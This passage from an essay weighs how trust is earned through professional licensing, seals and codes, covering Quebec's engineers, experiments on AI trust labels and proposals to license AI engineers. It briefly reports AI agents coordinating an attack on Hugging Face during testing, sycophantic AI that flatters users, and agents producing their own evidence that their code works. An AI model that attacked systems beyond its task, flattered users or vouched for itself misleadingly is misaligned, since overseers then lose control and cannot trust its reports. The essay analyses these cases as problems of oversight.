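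But the order was also advertising. In September 2019 it launched a new logo and a campaign to improve the profession's image, which it presented as a change of culture (Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, 2019). In March 2021 it began a two-year, $3 million campaign. Members paid $1.8 million of that through a special levy for advertisements about what engineers contribute to society. The campaign opened with messages about how the order protects the public (Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, *Ing. Trois lettres de génie*, 2021). If the order polled people after those messages aired, the messages could account for some of the ten-point rise in trust in its supervision.

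If the order had become better at catching misconduct, advertising the improvement would help people place their trust well. But a campaign could raise the score just as much if nothing had changed, as the seal did for the invented house inspectors.

The passage of time is a third possible explanation. The headlines stopped, and people who were angry in 2013 may have forgotten about it by 2021 regardless of what the order did.

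Data from one province cannot separate the effects of the reforms, the trusteeship, the advertising and the passing of time, because they all overlapped. A comparison group would help. Suppose favourable opinion of engineers rose by 15 points in Quebec over eight years but stayed flat in Ontario. Something in Quebec would then explain the rise. If opinion of Quebec's accountants had also risen by 12 points, most of the rise would probably have nothing to do with engineers. Quebec's lawyers and doctors would be poor comparison groups because of the troubles that Allaire and Nadeau listed.

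The order may also have limited the damage. Without compulsory membership and a disciplinary office, favourable opinion might have fallen to 60 per cent instead of 72, or taken longer to recover, though nobody can observe that alternative. The case does show that a protected title and a disciplinary office are not enough to keep trust high when someone other than the order discovers members' misconduct.

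Better polling would not show whether Quebec's engineers became more honest. Researchers could measure conduct directly by comparing winning bids on city contracts with the cities' own cost estimates before and after the reforms, since collusion tends to raise winning bids. If the gap narrowed and stayed narrow after the commission ended, that would be evidence of better conduct.

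## Which signs of oversight raise trust in AI companies

The Quebec polls could not show what restored trust in engineers, but experiments can separate causes. Researchers show people descriptions of companies that differ in one feature, such as who sets their rules, and compare the ratings of trust. Such experiments are still fairly rare for AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of public attitudes, found that nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys and 12.4 per cent used survey experiments.

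### Whom Americans would trust with advanced AI

Surveys show that people want oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted for the research institute RAND in March and April 2025. Respondents rated, out of ten, how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. Seventy-eight per cent gave a rating of six or more, and 48 per cent gave a ten. The question didn't mention drawbacks such as higher prices or slower progress, so it was easy to agree with.

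The survey then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships.

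Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as no opinion. That may be right for many respondents, but someone who distrusted every institution on the list would have ticked the same box, and the survey had no "don't know" option to separate the two groups.

None of the options was a professional body, a licensing board or an independent panel of experts. The list also left out non-profits, although the earlier question had given a non-profit organisation as an example of an overseer. The wording does not separate running AI from overseeing it. A person can want an airline to fly the planes and a regulator to inspect them, and might want the same for AI. The survey therefore gives no evidence for or against professional oversight.

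People who want oversight most seem less willing to leave AI to companies. For each extra point respondents gave the importance of monitoring, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23 per cent higher, and their odds of choosing private firms were about 9 per cent lower. These figures adjust for age, sex, income and views on competition with China, but they are correlations.

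### Six hundred people rate invented companies

The most detailed experiment on AI companies comes from Singapore. For *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (2025), Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho asked 600 people in February 2024 to rate short descriptions of companies that make AI. Each description listed five features, each with three levels, which gives 243 possible companies. Every participant rated 40 of them. The researchers treated the first 13 as practice, without telling participants, and analysed the other 27, or 16,200 ratings from all participants.

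The table shows how many points each level added to a company's rating, compared with the level in the second column.

| Feature | Starting level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining how the technology works | No explanation | Selective: +0.87 | Full: +1.82 |
| Social benefit and customer feedback | Considers neither | Considers benefit, ignores feedback: +0.69 | Considers both: +1.52 |
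| Standards the company follows | Its own | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
| Training data | Small public set | Large public set: +0.43 | Small set made for the task: +0.02 |
| Conditions the technology can handle | Standard ones | Some complex ones: +0.12 | Many complex ones: +0.14 |

A company at the starting level on everything scored 2.87. The article does not give the range of the rating scale, but the best possible company would score about 7.4, so the scale probably ran to ten.

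The predicted scores of two invented companies show how much the features differ in weight. Company A follows international standards, trains on a large dataset and sells a product that works in many complex conditions, but it explains nothing, ignores feedback and has no view of how its product benefits society. Its predicted score is 2.87 + 0.62 + 0.43 + 0.14, or about 4.1. Company B follows only its own rules, trains on a small public dataset and sells a product that works only in standard conditions, but it explains its technology fully, considers the benefits to society and listens to customers. Its predicted score is 2.87 + 1.82 + 1.52, or about 6.2.

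Participants would trust Company B more by two points, even though Company A has the more capable product and must follow rules written by others. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people assume an AI product will work well enough for their own limited needs. That assumption would be reasonable for a film recommender but dangerous for software that controls an infusion pump. The descriptions did not mention what the AI was for.

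The experiment comes closer than most to testing a company's code of ethics, because "internal standards" meant a company's commitment to its own code of conduct. It shows that people prefer outside standards to a company's own. But every company described had standards of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company's own code is better than none.

A further task suggests that having only internal rules can count against a company. Participants chose between pairs of companies that were at the middle level on everything except one weak feature each. They chose the company with only internal standards 40 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the company that explained nothing and 64 per cent for the company whose product handled only standard conditions. In a direct choice, 56 per cent preferred a company that considered neither social benefit nor feedback to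 one with only internal standards. The ratings implied the opposite order, so the ranking of these features depends partly on how researchers ask about them.

The advantage of international over national standards is also uncertain. It was only 0.15 points in the main ratings, and in the practice ratings national standards scored higher (0.52 against 0.40). In a national survey for RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), Singapore residents trusted their own government, universities and military to oversee AI but had little confidence in international organisations. People may favour an international standard without trusting any particular body that would write one.

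The sample and the setting limit what can be concluded from the Singapore results. Prissé and colleagues recruited people through Telegram groups for experiment participants, who may be practised at guessing what researchers want. Their average age was 32, and two thirds had a university-level education. The descriptions named no real company, whereas people rating OpenAI or Google already have an opinion of them. The descriptions also presented each feature as fact. Outside an experiment, people hear that a company listens to its customers mainly from the company itself.

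### What labels and seals do

The evidence is mixed on whether a label or seal showing that a product has been checked raises trust in AI. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, tested the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss non-profit foundation developed for digital services. To earn it, a company has to pass an outside audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

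In a sample representative by age and sex, 302 Swiss adults each picked a high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and a low-stakes one, such as route planning. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label. Trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones.

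All participants saw the label, so there was no comparison group. Between the two ratings, they also said how important each of the label's criteria was to them, which would have made the study's purpose fairly obvious. Some of the nine-point rise may be due to politeness. The foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample but had no part in the design or analysis.

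*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered study, found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. That could explain some of the disagreement between the studies, since a non-profit issued the Swiss label and most of the Swiss participants wanted a non-profit or the government in charge.

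When Scharowski and colleagues asked an open question about who should award a label, 49 per cent of answers named the government, 37 per cent a non-governmental organisation and 5 per cent a company. The remaining 9 per cent included ethics committees and consumer groups. Unlike RAND's respondents, these people could have named a professional body, but at most a handful did.

Another possible explanation is that labels help only products that people don't already trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) calls this a "trust tipping point", a level of trust above which a label adds nothing. The Swiss results fit this idea, since the label helped more where trust started lower. But a rating of 67 out of 100 also has less room to rise than one of 49.

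Later studies have not settled the matter. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports that certification labels increase AI adoption by raising trust. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. They found that the choice of word made no significant difference to how people judged specific scenarios.

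Most of these studies measure what people say about trust, but a larger experiment suggests that what they do may differ. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on labels for a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter users and agree with them. A label disclosing the sycophancy lowered people's ratings of the AI's moral trustworthiness by 0.18 standard deviations, a small drop, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. If praise works like warnings, a seal might raise survey ratings without changing whether people follow the AI's advice. The reverse is also possible, so ratings alone can't show how a seal affects behaviour.

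### Boards, codes and licences

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether people trust an AI company more if it has an ethics board, binds its engineers to a professional code or employs licensed engineers. The closest evidence is the Singapore result on internal standards and Pan's experiment on Facebook users' views of expert panels, neither of which involved professionals who could lose a licence.

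Researchers could fairly easily test which signs of oversight raise trust by describing the same hiring tool to several randomly chosen groups. One group would read only the description. Each of the other groups would also read one of three statements: that a company ethics board had reviewed the tool, that its developers had signed the ACM code, or that a licensed engineer had approved it and could lose her licence over a careless approval. Ratings of high-stakes AI in the Swiss study had a standard deviation of about 31 points. With that much variation, the researchers would need about 180 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a nine-point effect, and about 600 for a five-point effect.

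Engineers rate highly in British polls, so there is reason to expect that a licensed engineer's approval would raise trust, though the word "engineer" alone might account for the whole increase. Another group could read that an engineer without a licence had approved the tool, which would show what the licence itself adds.

### Trust that nothing has earned

Every sign in these experiments could raise trust without making any product safer. The clearest demonstration comes from Pfeuffer (2026), *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*. She showed 100 people in Germany and Austria fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label. She told them that green meant the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI to a high degree, yellow to an intermediate degree and red to a low one. In fact, she had assigned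 the colours at random, with no thresholds behind them.

Greener labels still raised people's trust, their intention to use the product and the price they were willing to pay. These people had good reason to believe what the researcher told them, but customers who rely on a label because they can't inspect the product usually can't check the label either.

People who knew more about AI responded more strongly to the colours, so education about AI may make people pay more attention to labels without helping them recognise meaningless ones.

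Pfeuffer also found that people rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one, the middle rating. If labelling is voluntary, a company that expects a red label therefore does better to skip the inspection. Scharowski and colleagues point out a similar weakness in seals that a product either has or lacks, since a product without one may have failed the audit or never taken it. Making both inspection and labelling compulsory would stop companies from hiding poor results this way.

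Well-meant advice can also help a company with an unsafe product earn more trust. *AI You Can Trust* (2025), from the Singapore researchers' own institute, the Lee Kuan Yew Centre for Innovative Cities, turns the results into nine recommendations for companies. One is to put explanation ahead of performance when talking about AI, because "the act of providing explanations" builds trust whether or not people understand them. But participants in the company experiment read only that the company provided an explanation, not the explanation itself, so the study shows that people like the idea of a company that explains itself.

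Participants may still have had a good reason to value explanations. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people expect others in society to evaluate the technology and tell them what they find. If so, publishing a full explanation is a useful sign as long as experts can check it and catch a company that is lying. But Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that AI companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security to limit outsiders' access, which makes it easier for the companies to overstate how responsible they are.

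### What makes a sign hard to fake

O'Neill's test for a credential is that careless people should find it harder to get. Suppose an AI seal brings a company $100,000 in extra profit and the audit costs $20,000. A careful company already does everything the auditor checks, so it gains $80,000 by applying. A careless company would first have to spend $150,000 fixing its product, so it would lose $70,000. Customers can then rely on the seal, because only careful companies gain by applying.

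If the auditor only reads the application form, the careless company can also get the seal for $20,000, and customers learn nothing from it. Raising the fee to $90,000 wouldn't help, because both companies would still gain $10,000. Customers can learn something from the seal only if its cost comes from fixing the faults.

If the audit is thorough instead and the seal becomes worth $200,000, the careless company can spend $170,000 on repairs and the audit and still come out ahead. Customers can no longer tell from the seal which company was careful to begin with, but every product that carries it has been through the repairs. Unlike trust in an empty seal, the public's trust in this one leads to safer products.

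By this standard, the signs that earned the most trust in Singapore are among the easiest to fake. A company can claim to listen to customers with almost no effort. An explanation also takes little effort to write, and is risky for a careless company only if someone competent reads it. Passing an audit against an international standard would usually take more effort, but it added only about a third as much trust as a full explanation.

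Companies can also fake a sign of oversight by misusing a real mark. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European rules. Some companies print it on products that don't meet those rules. The researchers add that this misuse led to extra certification labels, which confused consumers further. A mark therefore needs someone to look for companies that misuse it and punish them.

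Customers may turn against some bad products that carry a seal. The AI vendor OwnYourAI, summarising an experiment on certified AI, reports that unreliable performance damaged trust more when the system was certified, because people had expected more of it. This loss of trust depends on users noticing the fault. They will notice a voice assistant that mishears them every day, but a rejected job applicant is unlikely to discover that a certified hiring tool marks down people like her.

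The issuer of a seal has to look for hidden faults. The Austrian research centre Know Center (2026) advertises its new seal as standing for "verified quality and transparency" and presents trust as "a key competitive factor". How useful such a seal is depends on what the issuer checks, how often it refuses a company and whether it publishes the refusals. The Swiss label lasts three years, with two audits in that time, and its owner published the criteria. But several people whom Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that none of the criteria covered how often the AI gave the right answer, and some worried that omitting this could encourage "blind trust".

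## Whether AI work can be made a profession

Unlike labels and seals, which certify products, a licence certifies the people who make them. The most detailed plan for licensing AI engineers comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University in New York. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to.

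One of Sharma's examples is the AI tools that developers rushed out in 2020 to diagnose Covid-19 or predict how patients would fare. A review she cites examined 731 of them and found five that predicted adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Another review found that none of the 62 tools it examined were fit for clinical use. Developers had made basic errors in training and testing, yet hospitals were already using some of the tools. Sharma thinks an engineer who could lose her livelihood over such an error would hesitate to sell the tool.

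### A licence to build commercial AI

Under Sharma's plan, anyone who builds AI products for sale would need a licence. Candidates would have to complete standardised training, which she thinks should include safety and ethics, and prove their competence. University researchers and open-source volunteers would be exempt because they don't offer the public a service. A licensing board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Training a model clearly would, but Sharma leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the model should count. The board could also create several grades of licence, much as nurse practitioners are now licensed to do some work that only doctors used to do.

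This goes much further than American engineering licences, because it has no industrial exemption. Nearly everyone who builds AI products works for the company that sells them, so an exemption like the one for manufacturers would leave hardly anyone to license.

The research exemption could open a different gap. Suppose a company's research division spends a year training a model, and a small product team then connects it to a customer service app. If the training counts as research, only the product team needs licences, even though the researchers made most of the choices that determine how the model behaves. To close this gap, the board would have to treat training as practice whenever a company plans to sell the model.

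Sharma wants Congress to create one federal board, so that the rules don't vary by state. The board would include lay people, and she suggests that half its members be people who don't practise AI engineering. The board and professional associations would write technical and ethical standards far more detailed than ACM's code. Her model is the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years. Colleagues and members of the public could complain to a tribunal, which could order retraining, suspend a licence or revoke it.

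Sharma calls this a system in which engineers police themselves. But she suggests giving enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, in case engineers won't punish each other. American accountants already have a similar arrangement, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces their standards.

### What would count as malpractice

Malpractice is a professional's failure to take the care that competent colleagues customarily take. American courts have generally refused to apply this standard to programmers, partly because programmers are not licensed. If AI engineers were, people harmed by a product could sue its engineer even if they had never dealt with her, and her employer could not remove that right by contract.

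Under Sharma's proposal, expert witnesses would tell the court what competent AI engineers do. Some mistakes would be obvious, such as using data from Mumbai to predict the weather in La Paz. On unsettled questions, an engineer who followed a respectable minority view would not be liable. Following a rule from the Hyatt Regency case, Sharma would also make whoever gives a product final approval responsible for all the work on it, from choosing the data to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults.

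The Hyatt case also shows a weakness in relying on custom. The Missouri court rejected Jack Gillum's appeal to customary practice among structural engineers, but that was a disciplinary case. In the kind of malpractice suit Sharma describes, the jury would have to defer to a custom that experts confirmed, so engineers could protect themselves by all being equally careless. Sharma relies on strict enforcement and lay board members to keep standards high.

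### Standing up to an employer

A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would make her commit malpractice. Sharma thinks a licensed AI engineer could refuse an order to cut corners on the same grounds. She said in an interview for *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers* (Gosier, 2026) that a profession would let engineers dissent without having to resign. A licence would also belong to the engineer, who could take it to a competitor or use it to attract investors to her own company.

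Before Sharma's article, *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) had proposed a single AI profession with national registers, so that developers could refuse unethical work without losing out to someone less scrupulous.

The game between the two infusion pump engineers shows what a licence could add to a code. With no penalty, each engineer gained a point by signing, whatever the other did. With a licence, signing could bring an expected penalty of *e* points, the chance of losing the licence multiplied by the points lost with it. If *e* is more than 1, refusing is always better, so neither engineer needs the trust in the other that Davis's convention depends on. If losing the licence means losing 20 points, the chance of losing it has to be above 1 in 20 for refusing to be always better.

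The law would also stop the manager from taking the form to an unlicensed contractor, which was how the convention among engineers broke down.

Under a licensing board, the chance of punishment may be below 1 in 20. Missouri's board acted only after a walkway collapse had killed 114 people, and a biased hiring program is harder to notice. Sharma acknowledges that medical boards are short of staff and money, and quotes a description of professional discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". She wants the government to fund the AI board properly and open its proceedings to the public.

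Malpractice suits might deter engineers less than Sharma hopes, because she expects employers to pay for their insurance. Engineers have less reason to refuse when an insurer pays the damages, so the main deterrent would have to be the risk of losing their licences, which no insurer can restore.

According to Fordham, a policy adviser mentioned Sharma's article at a Senate subcommittee hearing. In the October 2026 interview, however, Sharma said that professionalising AI work was "not a quick fix" that Congress could achieve by passing a licensing law. She wanted engineers from different companies to meet, share information and build up their skills first, because that is how professions develop. The failure of the American software engineering exam is consistent with her view, since the exam offered a licence to people who had not asked for one.

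### Britain's register

BCS, the British professional body for computing, has about 70,000 members and runs a public register of technology professionals. In 2024 its ethics specialists called for a licence for every technologist in a high-stakes AI role and for safe whistleblowing channels, UKAuthority reported. BCS's *Trustworthy Technology* (2025) recommended that the government make registration, with a code of conduct, a condition of all public-sector technology jobs and extend the requirement to contractors, beginning with their lead and senior staff. BCS considered a register especially important for people who build systems that decide who gets essential services, handle data such as medical records or run critical infrastructure.

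This route probably needs no new law because it depends on the government's power as an employer and customer. A government that hired only registered technologists would create the employer demand that sustains chartered status in Britain and that the American software exam lacked.

The register would not cover everyone who shapes a product. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from an American company, a registered person might manage the contract and install the tool, but the people who trained the model would not have to be on any register.

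BCS supported its case with a YouGov poll of 2,202 British adults in August 2025. Eighty-five per cent agreed that IT professionals whose systems affect the public should have to join a register and follow an independent code, "like doctors or lawyers". Eighty-two per cent wanted chartered or registered status for AI roles with a high impact on people's lives. Three quarters said they would trust a registered professional more, including 21 per cent who would trust them a lot more.

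The figures show broad sympathy for the idea, but the poll doesn't appear to have mentioned costs or delays, and comparing IT staff with doctors invited people to agree. Respondents were also predicting their own reactions, and Wischnewski and colleagues' work on seals suggests the real effect could be smaller. BCS, which runs the register, also has an interest in the result.

YouGov asked who should be responsible for high standards in IT and let respondents choose several answers. Only half chose an independent professional body like BCS, followed by 46 per cent for the government, 42 per cent for employers, 41 per cent for a dedicated regulator and a third for technology companies. People seem to want several overseers.

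### What a register would have done about Horizon

BCS often justifies its campaign by pointing to the Post Office scandal. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 people who ran local British post offices were wrongly prosecuted because faulty accounting software called Horizon made money appear to be missing. Senior officials knew the system had severe problems. When the public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025, BCS (2025) called for "professional standards with real clout" for everyone responsible for technology, including chief executives and boards. Howl, BCS's head of policy, made the same argument in *Without professional standards in tech, an AI Post Office scandal is inevitable*.

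Professional standards would have given a developer who knew about the faults a reason to object and perhaps a body to complain to. But BCS's own list of what went wrong covers much more than developers' conduct, including the legal presumption that computer evidence is accurate, poorly trained expert witnesses, directors who didn't understand the technology and a weak culture of whistleblowing.

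A change in the law of evidence might have protected the defendants more directly. Courts presumed that Horizon worked, so each defendant had to cast doubt on a system she couldn't inspect. If prosecutors had needed to prove that it worked, a missing sum on a screen would not have been enough to convict, however badly the programmers had behaved. A professional register can't change that presumption, so Howl's claim that an AI version of the scandal is inevitable without professional standards gives too much weight to one cause.

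### Checking as a profession

In September 2026 BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, argued for professionalising a narrower kind of work, AI assurance, which means checking whether an AI system does what its supplier claims and is safe to use. She called it an "emerging profession" at a technology conference in Edinburgh, according to O'Sullivan's *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (2026). BCS leads a consortium of government, industry and standards bodies that is meant to lay the profession's foundations. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) gives the consortium's aims as building trust in AI and helping the economy grow through responsible adoption. Those aims could conflict when an assurer has to tell a company that its product isn't ready.

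Licensing assurers has practical advantages over licensing everyone who builds AI. Assurers are far fewer, and their work already produces a judgment that someone can sign. A customer or regulator can require a registered assurer without telling companies whom to hire as programmers.

The weak point in licensing checkers is that the clients they check may also pay them. Sharma presents the history of accountants, who are licensed checkers, as evidence that professions learn to serve the public. But critics found fault with accounting standards or oversight after the Great Depression, Enron and the 2008 financial crisis. Licensed accountants who depended on their clients for fees did not prevent those failures.

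### Certificates and advice from regulators

Practitioners can already get voluntary certificates. BCS awards the title Chartered IT Professional, which it says validates technical skill and professional behaviour. Four in five members who answered its 2026 survey wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* discusses a less demanding idea, an oath that technologists sign publicly in return for a digital badge on their online profiles. People without a certificate or badge could still do the work.

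Anyone can get a badge by signing an oath, so by O'Neill's test the badge gives little information about its holder. Passing an exam shows that someone knows the material, but not that they apply it under pressure.

Certificates in AI also go out of date quickly. ISACA, an international association that certifies IT auditors and security managers, faces this problem. Shepherd (2026), in *Inside ISACA’s race to help its members stay current*, reported from its European conference that security and governance professionals have to move faster than ever just to keep up. An exam about managing chatbots would have covered little of what organisations now need for AI agents, which Holt, in *Chatbot-only governance is over*, lists as identity controls, points at which a human must approve an action, monitoring of what agents do, and a way to shut them down fast.

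Engineering regulators have mostly told members how to use AI, not how to build it. The Texas board's advisory and NSPE's opinion on the environmental engineer both leave responsibility with the person who seals the work. In Britain, the Engineering Council's *Engage October 2025* (2025) announced the conclusions of a working group on a narrower matter, AI in registering engineers and recognising degree programmes.

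Sophie Fallaha, an engineer who runs a Montreal centre for AI governance, and three colleagues wrote in the members' magazine of Quebec's order of engineers (OIQ, 2026) that the digital sector had often left design teams alone to protect the public interest, without adequate tools or supervision. They argued that engineers, who already have a legal duty to the public, should act as guarantors of responsible AI. This was their opinion, not a ruling, but the order could in principle turn it into one for its members. Most people who build AI in Quebec need not be members unless their work counts as engineering under provincial law.

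### What made licensing enforceable elsewhere

Engineering licences work best when practitioners agree on what good work looks like, one identifiable person signs off on the work, the law bars unlicensed people from doing so, and the project stays in one place. AI products differ greatly in how many of these conditions they meet.

| | Bridge in an American state | Diagnostic AI in one hospital | General-purpose AI model |
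|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed knowledge | Detailed standards for loads and materials | Good agreement on how to test accuracy | Little agreement on how to show that a model is safe |
| Person who signs | Engineer in responsible charge | Whoever approves the installation could | One person could, but couldn't know all the work |
| Bar on unlicensed people | Yes | None on the developers; the hospital could set its own | None |
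| Place | One site | One hospital | Developed in one country, used in many |

The Covid-19 tools failed on things experts already understood, such as how to test a tool on patients unlike those in its training data. A licence could screen out people who don't know how to do this. General-purpose models are a harder case. The engineers at OpenAI whose models broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were probably as well qualified as any in the field, so an exam would not have kept them out.

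The law professor Bryan Choi has argued that AI engineering is too new, and its practitioners agree too little on standards, for courts to apply a malpractice standard. The ACM opposed licences for software engineers on similar grounds in 1999. But Sharma thinks licensing would force engineers to agree on standards. She points to nineteenth-century American medicine, which improved after doctors pressed for licences and longer training. Before that, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write.

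Medicine's history supports her view that setting a minimum standard is useful while knowledge is still poor, but it doesn't show that licensing produces the missing knowledge. Medical schools improved partly because sciences such as bacteriology gave them something better to teach. The board could write most of its rules for a hospital tool now, but for a general-purpose model it would have to license people to meet a standard that nobody has yet written, and the public would probably take the licence as an assurance of safety.

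### A profession without a common aim

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) found that AI development, unlike medicine, lacks common aims, a professional history with settled norms, proven ways to turn principles into practice, and legal accountability. Doctors share the aim of restoring health, while AI developers may be building a film recommender, a weapon or a cancer test. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) made the same comparison and asked who any standards would bind, given that software engineers need no licence.

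Deciding whom to regulate is fairly simple, because a licensing law would define who belongs to the profession. American medicine also had no settled membership until the states decided who could practise.

The objection about aims is stronger, but it applies to engineering too. Civil engineers build both hospitals and prisons under codes that share one priority, public safety. That priority is enough to condemn an untested pump, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer should build a face-recognition system that works as designed, which Sharma hopes a profession would help her refuse to do. Engineers who agree about safety may disagree about policing, so a board that banned such work would be making policy for everyone else.

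Mittelstadt noted that medicine's narrower aims make it easier to develop standard practices. AI work could also be divided into fields with narrower aims. People who build AI for hospitals share an aim with doctors, and Sharma herself expects AI engineering to split into specialities. Mittelstadt's objection would therefore apply much less to a licence for medical AI than to a single licence for all AI work.

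### Self-interest and borders

Critics of licensing suspect professionals of using it to keep others out. Sharma replies that these critics have generalised from silly cases such as hair braiding, and that even they accept licences where customers can't judge the work. But anyone who proposes a new licence has to answer the White House review, which found little evidence that stricter rules improve quality.

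AI has an additional problem. A handful of companies employ most of the people who understand the largest models, and those people would be the natural experts on the board. Sharma points out that AI companies have supported an agency to license AI systems, possibly because small rivals couldn't afford to comply. She thinks licensing individuals would instead help small companies, since engineers could take their licences to a start-up. That is plausible if the licence is cheap to get, but if it requires an approved degree and insurance, a large employer can pay for both more easily than a start-up can.

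Sharma relies partly on antitrust law to restrain a self-serving board, citing the Supreme Court's decision against North Carolina's board of dental examiners, a state body dominated by dentists. Her AI board would be federal, and antitrust law may not restrain a federal agency in the same way, so the balance of its members would matter more.

Borders limit what any national licence can do. Sharma told Gosier that slowing American companies would achieve little without an international agreement, because China is producing comparably powerful models. A company could also move training to a country without a licensing law, or use a foreign model that anyone can download.

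A country could instead require a licensed person within its borders to approve each sensitive use of a model, wherever the model was trained. Each use would then be a local project, as a bridge is. An engineer at a hospital, for example, couldn't examine how a foreign company built a model, but she could test it on the hospital's own patients and refuse to sign if the company withheld information. This would give the country some leverage over foreign developers who want its business, but it wouldn't address harm that a model causes before anyone installs it.

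### Who signs when AI does the work

Licensing assumes that the licensed person did the work or directed it. In October 2026 Google DeepMind said that AI wrote most of its production code, but that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The other 12 per cent or so had no human involvement, and a person who contributes to a change may only correct one line.

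An engineer who steers an AI agent might meet NSPE's definition of responsible charge by setting the requirements, choosing the design and deciding which tests the code must pass, but would not meet it by approving whatever the agent produces.

Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, argue that people can't feasibly inspect everything AI agents write, and would tire if they tried. They propose that developers instead examine evidence of whether the code meets its requirements, what the agent assumed and where it was uncertain. Other AI agents would keep monitoring the program after its release. The paper also calls for responsibility for each decision to be clearly assigned and enforceable.

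An engineer's signature on AI work could mean she is fairly confident that it contains no more than a stated number of serious faults. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 changes to a program, 1,200 of them without human involvement. Reading all 1,200 at 20 minutes each would take an engineer 400 hours, but she could check a random quarter of them in 100 hours. If 11 of the 1,200 had serious faults, she would have about a 4 per cent chance (0.75^11) of missing all 11. So if she finds none, she can be fairly confident that no more than ten of the 1,200 have serious faults.

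Ten serious faults might be tolerable in a program that schedules warehouse shifts, but not in an infusion pump. The law would therefore have to define what the engineer is vouching for, since vouching that they checked a quarter of the code is different from vouching that it is safe. Pump makers might have to limit AI-written code to an amount people can read, or prove the critical parts correct mathematically.

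Relying on evidence is also risky when the same agent writes both the code and the evidence. An engineer who reads only an agent's own account of its work is in much the same position as Theodore Cooper, who accepted the Quebec Bridge design partly on trust. She needs tests that the agent did not write and can't change.

Agents can also act before anyone signs off on a finished product. Logan cited the Hugging Face attack, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents began communicating with one another and roughly 700 worked together to attack the platform. Nobody approved the attack, so there was no decision to sign. It also happened during testing, before there was a product to sell, so a licence that covered only commercial products would not have applied. Sharma left open whether testing models would count as AI engineering at all.

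A rule could instead make one person responsible for the conditions in which agents run. She would sign to confirm that the test environment was isolated, that someone was watching the agents and that a shutdown mechanism worked. Signing this would be more realistic than promising what a model will do, because other engineers could check each claim beforehand.

### Codes for people and codes for models

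AI companies also write codes for the models themselves. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) describes the draft "Humanist Code of Conduct" that Microsoft published in September 2026. The draft's overriding aim is to keep humans in meaningful control of AI. It forbids models to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations or try to evade human oversight. Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft. It invited public comments and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide its models from 2027.

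The name invites comparison with ACM's code, but the two documents do different jobs.

| | Code for people, such as ACM's | Code for models, such as Microsoft's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | A professional body | The company that sells the model |
| How it is supposed to work | People read it, learn it and hold one another to it | Engineers use it to train the model |
| What a breach is | Misconduct | A fault in the product |
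| Who can face a penalty | The person who broke it | The company or its staff |

Training a model to refuse weapons questions does not give the company's engineers a right to refuse an order. The model also has no licence that can be revoked, so when its output violates the code, someone has to ask who trained it, tested it and approved its release. A code for models can therefore make a product safer, but it can't replace a code for the people who make it.

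Codes for models raise another problem of professional ethics. In *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, Asscher and Musolesi (2026) point out that one model now gives legal advice, answers medical questions and translates documents, while most guidelines for AI list general values such as fairness and beneficence. A lawyer should take the client's side to some degree, whereas a translator should be faithful to the source text. A model asked to help a landlord write to a tenant has to balance serving the landlord against being fair to the tenant, and it will have learned habits for doing so from its training data, whether or not anyone chose them.

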